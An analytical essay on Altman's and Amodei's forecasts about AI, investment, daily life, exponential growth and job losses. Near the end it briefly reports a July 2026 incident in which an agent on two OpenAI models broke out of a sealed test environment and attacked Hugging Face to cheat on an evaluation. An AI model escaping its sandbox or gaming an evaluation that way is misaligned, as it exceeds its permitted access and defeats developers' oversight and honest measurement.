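Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. This conclusion depends on both the logarithmic relationship between spending and intelligence and the claim about value. The table below uses invented numbers, with intelligence rising by one unit for each tenfold increase in spending, and value measured in the same units as spending.

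| Spending | Intelligence | Value if it grows exponentially | Value if it grows faster than exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 320 | 1.8 million |

Ordinary exponential growth in value may not keep up with spending. In the third column, value roughly triples at each step while spending rises tenfold, so each round of investment looks worse than the last. In the final column, the multiplier grows at each step. Value lags behind spending at first, catches up when spending reaches 10,000, and is 18 times as large as spending at 100,000. So if both of Altman's premises are right, value must eventually grow faster than spending. The premises don't establish when that will happen, and an investor could lose money for several rounds first.

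The lack of a unit for intelligence matters less here than it might seem, because intelligence is only an intermediate step between money spent and value produced, and both of those can in principle be counted in dollars. But the argument then depends mostly on the claim about value, which is the only observation for which Altman offers no evidence.

Investors also need some of the value to reach them. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold in a year, a company selling it has to sell ten times as much to keep its revenue steady, or keep offering something better. Most of the benefit may go to customers, which would be excellent for society but a poor reason to invest. Altman had an obvious interest in the more cheerful conclusion, since OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise $40 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI*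 (2025). The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* called the essay a "soothing pill for investors" soon after the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek had caused a stock market crash.

Amodei expects diminishing returns to intelligence, while Altman expects increasing ones. Altman's logarithm also describes diminishing returns, but to money, since each extra dollar buys less intelligence. Both men could be right over different ranges. An AI engineer whose every line needs checking may save little time, but a slightly more reliable one could take over whole projects, so a small improvement might be worth a great deal. Once it can do the whole job, making it more intelligent may add much less.

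In Altman's three observations, value depends on intelligence, and intelligence depends on resources. They don't include other factors that could delay the value, such as waiting for an experiment, a permit or a customer's consent. The Decoder objected that intellectual ability doesn't automatically turn into social benefit, because ideas often meet resistance in political, economic and cultural institutions.

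Altman's own example includes such a factor, the need for human supervision. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that can handle most tasks of up to a couple of days that an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do. It won't have the biggest new ideas, and it will need "lots of human supervision and direction". Then he imagines a million of them, in every field of knowledge work. If one person can direct ten agents, a million agents need 100,000 supervisors. People who know what to ask for would then be scarce, at least until the agents need less supervision.

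### What stays the same in 2025

After discussing economics, Altman writes that "The world will not change all at once; it never does". This is true of most technologies, but it rules out very little, because a society could become unrecognizable in five years without changing all at once. His prediction that people will mostly spend their time in 2025 as they did in 2024 is more informative. He says they will still fall in love, create families, get in fights online and hike in nature. These examples leave out work, which a forecast about how people "mostly" spend their time must also cover.

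In the next paragraph, Altman forecasts huge long-term changes and adds that new occupations may not look much like today's jobs. He doesn't say when the short run ends. His next dated forecasts are for about 2035, which leaves roughly nine years open, so somebody who expected most office jobs to disappear by 2030 could agree with every sentence of the passage.

He had also written in "Reflections" that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The two forecasts are compatible, because a company's output can change a good deal before its employees notice much difference in their days.

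Journalists treated the passage in quite different ways:

- BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) quoted it in full, along with the paragraph that follows, and explained that Altman expected little change that year and much more later.
- The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says human-level intelligence is coming* left it out and quoted only the sentence about huge long-term changes, without its opening "But". Readers had no sign that a reassurance came just before.
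- SiliconANGLE omitted it too and led with the distribution of AI's benefits. It also applied the limits of the imagined software agent to AGI in general.
- The Decoder omitted it and told readers that Altman "predicts significant changes as early as 2025". That is a reasonable summary of "Reflections" but close to the opposite of what he wrote about daily life in "Three Observations".

None of these accounts misread Altman's one-year reassurance as a claim about decades, but those that left it out made him sound more alarming than he was. Altman later extended the reassurance himself, first to the 2030s in "The Gentle Singularity" and then in "Ten years" in December 2025. There he wrote that over the next decade daily life will "in some sense" change very little, but that in another sense people in 2035 will be able to do things that are hard to imagine now.

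OpenAI found some support in its own history for the idea that daily life stays much the same in the short run. For decades, people treated the Turing test, which asks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation, as a great milestone. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that when AI passed the popular version of the test, "not much about the world changed". This is good evidence that an impressive ability can arrive long before it changes daily life.

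This is a problem for the case for gradual release, however. People learn to live with a technology by noticing what it does to them. If each new system barely affects their lives, they get little practice for the huge changes that Altman expects later. If the systems change everything within months, people have no time to respond. Co-evolution needs effects that are large enough to notice and that arrive slowly enough to correct.

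### Land, capital and the compute budget

Altman qualifies the opening's optimism in the rest of the essay. He expects AGI to affect industries unevenly. He thinks some, which he doesn't name, will change "very little", while science will speed up so much that this may matter more than every other effect. He says the technical path looks fairly clear, but that public policy and collective opinion on how to bring AGI into society "matter a lot".

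He also expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, while luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land may become much more expensive. For some people, the increases could cancel out the savings. A household that spends $1,000 a month on rent and $2,000 on everything else would still spend $3,000 if its rent doubled and everything else halved in price. The landlord would receive all the savings. Altman wanted to tax land in 2021, partly for this reason, but he proposes no tax in 2025.

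Altman warns that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. He argues that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not guarantee more equality. As possible remedies, he suggests making AI as cheap as possible and, in what he calls a strange-sounding idea, giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" that would let them use a lot of AI.

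He had described the idea in more detail in May 2024, under the name "Universal Basic Compute". Everyone would get a slice of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. They would own part of AI's productivity rather than simply receive dollars. TechSpot doubted that governments would leave such a scheme alone, especially if OpenAI controlled it. It pointed to Worldcoin, another Altman project, which gives people digital currency after scanning their irises. Several countries had suspended Worldcoin over privacy.

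A person with no wages could use an allowance of computing power to get excellent advice, but could pay for food and rent with it only by selling it. It would provide an income only while computing power stayed scarce. If the price of a given amount of AI falls tenfold a year, a fixed allowance worth $1,000 today would sell for $1 after three years. A fixed share of the world's computing power would hold its value better, because the total would grow as the price fell. Altman doesn't say in "Three Observations" whether he means a fixed amount or a share, or whether people could sell it. He presents both cheap AI and a compute budget as ways to spread the benefits, but cheaper AI would reduce the budget's value.

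In "Our principles" Altman still wants to put AI with "a lot of compute power" into everyone's hands, but adds that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth.

Altman's last condition is political. He favors giving individuals more control over AI, including by releasing more of it openly, and accepts that this involves trade-offs with safety. On the "other likely path" he describes, authoritarian governments use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. This is a real danger, but there are more than two possibilities. A democracy could restrict the most dangerous uses of AI without spying on everyone, and freely available AI could help criminals as well as citizens. By April 2026 Altman had moved some way toward this view, writing that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more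 resilience".

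## June 2025: the argument of "The Gentle Singularity"

In February 2025 Altman expected daily life to stay mostly the same in the short run. Four months later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he extended this reassurance to the 2030s, when he also expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant". He therefore had to explain how life could stay manageable while science and industry speed up enormously. He gives four reasons at different points in the essay: wonders soon become routine, people can adapt to almost anything, new jobs followed the industrial revolution, and exponential growth is one smooth curve.

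### A takeoff that has already started

Altman opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing when crossing it, so the image suits his claim that the great change can begin without feeling abrupt. The image is less reassuring about where the change leads, because anyone who crosses the boundary can't avoid what lies at the center.

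Altman remarks that being close to superintelligence is so far much less weird than it seems it should be. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that the world will look strange only once superintelligence is built. If Mowshowitz is right, the calm of mid-2025 was not evidence of what life with superintelligence would be like, because nobody had built it yet.

Altman's later remarks make it harder to tell when the singularity is supposed to begin. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December he thought people were "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had in mind a more definite event, in which machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence and improve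 itself so fast that people could no longer predict or control what followed (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Altman's gradual version has no such moment, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Altman's dated forecasts become more tentative as they get further away:

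- 2025 "has seen" agents that can do real cognitive work, and writing computer code will never be the same.
- 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights.
- 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.
- By 2030, one person will be able to get much more done than in 2020.
- By 2035, people will have discovered things that are hard even to imagine now. "Maybe" they will solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next.

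Zvi calls the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 bold, depending on what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task. Robots have welded cars for decades, so Altman must mean something more general, but he doesn't say what.

Altman expects progress to speed up because AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". If researchers could do a decade's research in a year or a month, he writes, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He adds that scientists already report being two or three times more productive, though he doesn't name any. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Hanson's question doesn't refute the claim, because wages can lag behind output for years, but scientists' own estimates aren't enough to establish it.

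Riemer and Peter deny that current AI can improve itself. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing from its work, and people have to start another training run to make it smarter. This is true of a single model, but that model can still help build a better successor by writing code and preparing data. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that Claude was already speeding up their work. Altman had also conceded that what he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" is different from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

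Robots could form a second loop. People would make the first million humanoid robots by existing methods, and those robots would then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centers. Altman doesn't estimate how long this would take, saying only that robots that build other robots "aren't that far off". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from James Pethokoukis's pro-growth newsletter, put this stage in the late 2020s, and Zvi guessed 2028. Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubles annually and two and a half if it doubles every three months.

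Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity once machines build the data centers. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would cover the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. He concludes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". In 1954 the head of the American atomic energy agency predicted that electrical energy would be "too cheap to meter", but households still pay for electricity by the amount they use.

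### Getting used to wonders, and finding new jobs

Altman observes that people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel, and that those amazed by a life-saving diagnosis began to wonder when it would develop the cure. Wonders become routine, he writes, and then "table stakes", the minimum that everyone expects. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, made a similar argument in the interview *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), saying that most people had quietly adapted to AI abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier.

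This describes people's reactions well, but amazement is a poor measure of how much a technology disrupts their lives. A junior lawyer may stop marveling at contract-drafting software after a week and lose her job to it two years later. Zvi also doubts that people have got used to the AI they already have. He writes about AI every week and still hadn't found time to work out everything that OpenAI's o3 model could do. He thinks most people are busy, pick up a few easy uses and ignore the rest. If so, people are calm partly because they have been slow to adopt what AI can already do, and society would still have a lot of adjusting to do even if AI stopped improving.

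Altman's next reason is that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". Zvi gives decapitation as a counterexample. He adds that people can't adapt to losing the resources they need to survive, and that adapting won't let them compete with something far more capable than they are. Altman's "almost" allows for such cases, but his critics are worried about them.

People have adapted to machines that took over much of their work, though not always quickly or happily. The economist Betsey Stevenson writes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that when washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food entered American homes, standards rose at first. Women worked toward cleaner houses, whiter clothes and more elaborate meals instead of gaining much more free time. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers combined spent by the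 early 2010s.

Altman expects much the same pattern but presents it as good news. "Expectations will go up, but capabilities will go up equally quickly," he writes, and "we'll all get better stuff." If both rise together, people get better things without necessarily gaining time or feeling more satisfied. Stevenson says that many housewives came to feel that their constant activity had lost its purpose, which the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Women did build new lives, and the share of them in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century, but this took decades and depended on new laws and customs as well as new appliances.

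As evidence that people will find new things to do, Altman points to "job change after the industrial revolution". He is right that new jobs came and that the descendants of displaced workers ended up far richer. But the industrial revolution is a very poor example of a gentle transition. Frey's figures show that many British workers' pay stagnated for decades. Stevenson adds that life expectancy and infant mortality in England and Wales barely improved until the 1870s. She dates the start of the bad period to 1760, and the Factory Act that banned factory work for children under nine came more than 70 years later, in 1833.

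The precedent may also not apply if machines can do the new jobs. Zvi argues that earlier machines were tools that let people do more, whereas AI that is better than people at everything will take the new jobs as well, except where the work is valued only because a human does it. Altman offers a partial answer, which is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. The lasting popularity of chess supports him, but in most work the customer mainly cares about the result. Someone with a blocked drain, for example, will usually choose the cheapest person or machine that can clear it.

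Altman also expects at least some people to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces, which might keep them competitive. Zvi again argues against this using chess, where for a brief period a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone, but soon the human had nothing to add. He expects the same elsewhere, so a worker who plugged in would gain an advantage over other workers but still lose to the AI.

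### The mathematics of "one smooth curve"

Altman's last reason is mathematical. He writes that exponential progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve", so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

The first part of this is correct. Let *x* be whatever is growing, *x*₀ its starting level, *t* the time and *d* the doubling time. Then

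*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and over a further period *s* it grows by a factor of

*x*(*t* + *s*) / *x*(*t*) = 2^(*s*/*d*).

The date *t* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the curve has the same shape seen from any date. At each one, *x* is eight times what it was three doubling times earlier and an eighth of what it will be three doubling times later. Someone in 2020 or 2030 would see a flat past and a steep future.

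The doubling time *d* does appear, however, and it determines how much change people have to live through:

| Doubling time | Growth during a two-year training course | Growth during a four-year term of office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 3 months | 256 times | 65,536 times |

All four curves are equally smooth, and they would be identical if time were measured in doublings. But elections, training courses and pregnancies don't get shorter when the doubling time does. A student on a two-year course might cope if the field doubles before graduation, but if it grows 256-fold, most of the course would be useless.

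Smooth progress does give people early warning, as Altman's gradual releases do, but a warning helps less when AI's capability doubles faster. In the year a government might take to act on a warning, AI would become about 1.4 times as capable if its capability doubled every two years, but 16 times as capable if it doubled every three months.

The self-reinforcing loops described in the essay would also shorten the doubling time. Suppose it is two years now, and AI then lets researchers do a decade's work in a year. If progress keeps pace with research, the doubling time falls to 2.4 months. A four-year term would then contain 20 doublings, which multiply *x* by about a million. If researchers did a decade's work in a month, the doubling time would be about six days, and a term would contain 240 doublings, which multiply *x* by a 73-digit number. A shortage of energy, materials or experimental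 results would stop the growth before then.

A milder acceleration can also mislead the people living through it. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. After the first four-year term, with two doublings and fourfold growth, a voter could truthfully say that everything had been manageable so far. The second term would bring five more doublings, or 32-fold growth. Something would have to break the pattern within ten years, because otherwise infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

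Altman similarly asks readers to think back to 2020. He suggests that having something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded crazy then, yet the five years in between felt fairly ordinary. But by his own account the past always looks flat, so those ordinary years can't show whether the doubling time is steady or about to fall sharply.

Altman writes that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating", but he expects living through it to feel gentle. The word "gentle" has misled some readers about the speed he expects. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* described him as stressing "a gentle curve rather than a rapid acceleration" and called his timeline "decelerated".

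By December 2026, Altman seemed less confident that anyone could predict where AI progress was heading. He said it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do and how quickly, and that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*). An exponential with a known doubling time is easy to extrapolate, so if he can't predict three years ahead, either the doubling time is uncertain or nobody knows what another doubling would mean for everyday life.

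### Families, creativity, games and lakes

Altman writes that the 2030s "may not" be wildly different in "the most important ways", and gives love of family, creativity, games and swimming in lakes as examples of what will continue. He writes that the decade is "likely" to be wildly different in other ways, so he is more confident about the differences than about the continuity.

Zvi replies that people did all four things in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. By that standard, the Bronze Age and the present are also "not wildly different." He concludes that Altman is essentially asserting that people will be alive in the 2030s. That forecast has some content, since Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that treated human extinction from AI as a serious risk, but it doesn't describe the kind of society people will live in.

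People can also keep loving their families while family life changes greatly. Machines that replaced human muscle "transformed families, communities, and our very notion of human value", Stevenson writes. When farms needed fewer workers, American parents could send their children to high school, which created a protected adolescence. Women took paid jobs in large numbers, and many men lost the social standing that came from physical labor and a steady wage. Some of those who lost their jobs also withdrew as partners, parents and neighbors. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that people would still love their families in 2000 without foreseeing who would earn the money, how long children would stay in school or whether a wife could open her own bank account.

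In Altman's defense, he may be describing what matters most to people rather than society as a whole. He writes about "the most important ways", and most people probably do care more about loved ones, play and creativity than about how their economy is organized. He could say that if these survive, so does what makes life worth living. Some of Stevenson's evidence supports him. In a Gallup survey of 132 nations, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to feel that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, although the difference disappears after allowing for religion. In Japan, *ikigai*, the feeling that life is worth living, depends much more on volunteering and community life than on income. If meaning depends so little on income, it might well survive a revolution in how people earn their living.

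But these sources of meaning can weaken within a generation. Stevenson reports that the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, mostly before the pandemic, and that one in three now say they are lonely. A sentence like Altman's would have been true in both years, since people still had friends in 2020, but losing two-thirds of the time spent with them is a large and important change. Social media feeds are a plausible cause, though Stevenson doesn't test this. Altman calls them an example of misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences.

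Altman's list of things that will last, which mentions families and lakes, does not include paid work or government, so it is not a forecast that either will stay as it is. Later in the essay he says that "whole classes of jobs" will go away, which he calls one of the "very hard parts".

Pethokoukis is more sympathetic to the idea of a gentle singularity, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. Altman's argument is different, because he expects people to "assimilate new tools quickly". If Pethokoukis is right, life will feel gentle because new technologies arrive late, and the abundance that Altman promises for the 2030s may be late too. Pethokoukis doubts Altman's timeline, and in June 2025 he could find no sign of it in broad economic data, business adoption rates or financial markets.

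He also thinks Altman wrote the essay partly to calm people. Amodei had just warned of mass unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Altman was less soothing in conversation with the podcaster Theo Von six weeks after publishing the essay. He agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI, though he still offered a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). This suggests that the essay's calm tone was partly a choice, though not that the essay was insincere.

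### Who has to act, and how fast

Altman attaches several conditions to his optimism. The table shows whom he expects to meet each one and when.

| Condition | Who acts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| "Good governance", alongside abundant intelligence and energy | Nobody named | No date |
| A solution to the alignment problem | "We" | Before the push to make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
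| Superintelligence not too concentrated with any person, company or country | "We" | After alignment |
| Broad bounds on what users may do with it | "Society" | No date, but "the world" should start discussing them soon |
| A new social contract | "We" | Gradually, over "a few decades" |

Altman mentions no legislature, court, regulator or international body. He also uses "we" to mean different groups. He explains that the "we" building a brain for the world is the whole AI industry, but the "we" who will adopt a new social contract must be entire countries, which make such decisions quite differently from a company.

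Altman's only indication of how long these changes might take is "a few decades", which is much slower than his forecasts for technology. If he means 30 years, the new social contract would be complete around 2055, but he expects intelligence to become abundant in the 2030s. Someone whose occupation disappears in 2032 would need an income that year, long before the new contract was complete. Altman argues that the world will be getting richer so quickly that it can "seriously entertain" policies it never could before. He doesn't say which policies, and the writer Matthew Yglesias wished that he would.

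Such policies need political support as well as wealth. The US is one of the richest countries in the world, but as one commenter on Pethokoukis's article pointed out, Congress couldn't even agree to keep the enlarged child tax credit from the pandemic. The commenter exaggerates in saying that the credit eliminated child poverty, but it did cut it sharply.

Zvi gives a better excuse for Altman's silence than Altman does. He argues that anyone who names a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable will attract attacks and gain nothing, and that people could settle the details later with superintelligent help. But Zvi doubts that ordinary people could still enforce a social contract once AI does all the work. He expects a very rich world to treat its less fortunate members rather well, even though nothing would compel the elite to do so.

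The plan depends most on alignment. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, thought Altman's social media example was misleading because it suggests that engineers can already make AI pursue a goal and only have to choose a better one. Lifland worries most that they won't be able to make a superintelligence pursue any chosen goal. Zvi objects that social media feeds are well aligned with the companies that run them. Somebody therefore has to decide whose wishes an AI should follow. Altman wants it to act on what people "collectively really want" and also wants to give individual users a lot of freedom, and these will sometimes conflict. He leaves it to society to set the boundary and says that the sooner the discussion starts the better, but he doesn't propose a boundary.

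He thinks humanity is close to building superintelligence, but he also doesn't say what should happen if it arrives before anyone has solved alignment. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's security governance and reject the idea of an AI "going rogue". Even on these milder readings, the models did something their developers didn't want, 13 months after Altman made alignment the first step of his plan.

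In December 2026 Altman added a condition about speed that is missing from "The Gentle Singularity". He said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. Stanciuc reports that he wants AI companies to agree on those limits. According to Sanders, he also wants governments to limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people, so that people can still understand it and predict what is coming. He considers limits on self-improvement more important than giving everybody access to new models before companies use them to automate research. In 2025 he had relied on society to adapt to accelerating progress, but he now also wanted limits on that progress, at least until people "get smarter".

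## Job-loss warnings and "The Adolescence of Technology", 2025 to January 2026

In an Axios interview published on 28 May 2025, thirteen days before Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", Amodei made a much harsher forecast for the same years. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In October 2024 he had expected almost everyone to stay employed in the short term because there would still be work that AI couldn't do. He defended the new forecast in "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026, and readers have disagreed about whether he had changed his mind or was just writing about a different subject.

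### How executives and economists replied

Amodei expected the harm to arrive together with the benefits. He described to Axios one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced and 20% of people don't have jobs. The article also described a possible sequence in which employers would stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their staff with AI. Graduates unable to find work would suffer first.

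His two figures don't fit together very well. Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute in Washington, answered that losing half of those jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labor-market turnover (ITIF, 2025). Roughly 5 million Americans leave or lose a job each month, so if Atkinson counts all of them, he means about 7.5 million jobs. Even if none of those people found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to just under 9%. To reach 20%, the losses would have to spread far beyond entry-level office work. But turnover is a poor measure of the harm, because employers usually refill the jobs people leave and would not refill these.

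Other executives mostly disagreed with Amodei. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this and pointed out that Amodei wanted a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Huang also argued that companies hire more people whenever they become more productive, but that depends on whether customers want more of what they sell. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of a grocery shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one supervisor. Productivity rises but employment falls, because the kiosks don't lead customers to buy more groceries.

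Altman sided with Huang. Asked on stage in June 2025 whether he believed the prediction, he said "No, I don't," according to Barchart. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said there was "no evidence" that businesses were "wholesale replacing entry-level jobs". According to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, they argued that technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei suggests. Lightcap was describing mid-2025, so his remark couldn't refute a forecast that reached to 2030. Altman had also written two weeks earlier that "whole classes of jobs" would go away, so the disagreement is largely about timing. Bill Gates, whom Fortune (2025) listed among the optimists, likewise expected some "dislocation" for entry-level graduates before new jobs appeared.

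Some experts partly agreed with Amodei. Good Morning America's *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) reported that AI could eliminate, or at least reshape, many entry-level jobs. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) warned that chief executives who cut staff too early might regret it, as some companies were already backtracking.

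Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the public to ignore Amodei and listen to economists. He named Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*. But these economists don't all agree. Tawil puts Acemoglu among the "patient", who expect change to take decades, and Autor and Brynjolfsson among the "excited", who think AI could create more work than it destroys if institutions steer it well. Brynjolfsson also commented on drafts of both of Amodei's essays.

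Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT, gave his own reply in April 2026, recorded in the university's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026). He thinks such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office jobs are. Whether workers lose their jobs depends on how organizations adopt AI, whether new jobs appear and how wages respond, according to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction*. The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reported that economists had by then become less dismissive of the threat. But a month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026) still described them as quite skeptical of mass joblessness.

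### The farming example and four reasons to doubt it

Amodei answered his critics in "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. He writes that some accused him of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, and that others missed the one-to-five-year range and thought he was describing the present. He agrees that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

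Amodei uses the history of farming to show that he understands how labor markets normally recover. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better plows made farmers more productive, and their wages rose. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, which let farmers do much more of the remaining work. Wages, and perhaps even the number of farmers, continued to rise. This is an example of Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of something overall once it becomes more efficient. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices.

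The middle stage can mislead workers. If machines do a share *a* of a job, each worker can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before, which is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. As long as customers keep buying the extra output, the job can look safer and better paid every year until shortly before machines do all of it and the job disappears.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* uses the same history to argue for optimism. Real income per American worker is now about 25 times as high as in the 18th century, and labor still receives about two-thirds of national income. A farmer of that time who heard about combine harvesters might have expected workers to become poor and the machines' owners to take most of the income. Amodei accepts the history but would "bet pretty strongly against" it repeating, for four reasons.

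Amodei begins with speed, writing that in two years AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. Farm work never declined that fast. Even between 1945 and 1970, when the farm share of American employment fell from about 16% to 4%, it took about 12 years to halve. Amodei concedes that speed alone doesn't prevent a recovery, though it makes the transition more painful. He also warns in a footnote that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

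The breadth of AI's abilities is a better reason to doubt that workers will recover. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so graduates could switch fields if AI disrupted only one of them, but not if it disrupted all three at once. AI would also be good at many of the new jobs that normally appear after old ones vanish. LeCun denies that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, none of which caused long-term mass unemployment. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes a similar point from Goldman Sachs, that predictions of machines reducing the need for labor have "a poor track record". That record is a good reason to demand strong evidence from Amodei, but it comes entirely from machines that couldn't do most of the new jobs, so it can't show what would happen with a machine that could do them.

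Amodei also argues that AI advances from lower to higher ability. He says Anthropic's models went from "a mediocre coder" to "a strong coder" to "a very strong coder". In his view, people who lack a particular skill can retrain, but those whose general ability falls below the AI's can't do much about it, and he fears they could become an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass". This argument doesn't fit his headline forecast well, because a first-year associate at a law firm usually has plenty of ability and little experience, so a technology that replaced the least able people first would not start with her. Huang had said the opposite about AI's present effects, that it helps people who know less about technology to catch up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*. Both men could be right at different times, if AI helps weak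 programmers at first and later replaces them.

Finally, Amodei expects AI companies to repair weaknesses quickly. New machines usually leave gaps that people fill. If loading a widget machine takes a worker 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, each worker can make 100 times as many. With AI, companies collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them. Most such weaknesses have disappeared within months. One example is that early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent flaw.

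Reliability may be harder to fix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought "only modest reliability gains", Tawil reports. If an AI is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check all of its work. Two results from March 2026 also show that performance depends heavily on the kind of task. On jobs that take professionals about seven hours, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as a human's or better 83% of the time. On freelance projects that take people several days, the best system met the human standard 4.17% of the time. The second result shows that large gaps remained that month, but it doesn't refute Amodei's claim, which is about how fast they close.

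### Slow adoption, physical work and the human touch

Amodei accepts Altman's point that technology takes time to spread. He has met companies that will need years to adopt AI, so his range for job losses extends to five years, even though he expects AI to be capable of most or all jobs much sooner. But he says slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". Start-ups may help older companies adopt AI, or they may take those companies' customers while employing far fewer people, in which case adopting AI slowly wouldn't protect the older companies' workers. He also worries that Silicon Valley could become an economy of its own, running at a different speed from the rest of the world.

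But start-ups can't get around every obstacle. A new law firm that relies on AI still needs licensed lawyers and someone who is liable for its mistakes. Tawil notes that factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their buildings to make the most of electricity, even though they could compete throughout that time.

Amodei considers physical work less safe than he did in 2024, when he expected people to keep an advantage in it "for a significant time". He writes that machines already do much of the work in factories and will soon do much of the driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. He suspects that people won't be able to rely on physical work for long. It would also be of limited use to office workers in the meantime, since a laid-off analyst can't become an electrician in a month.

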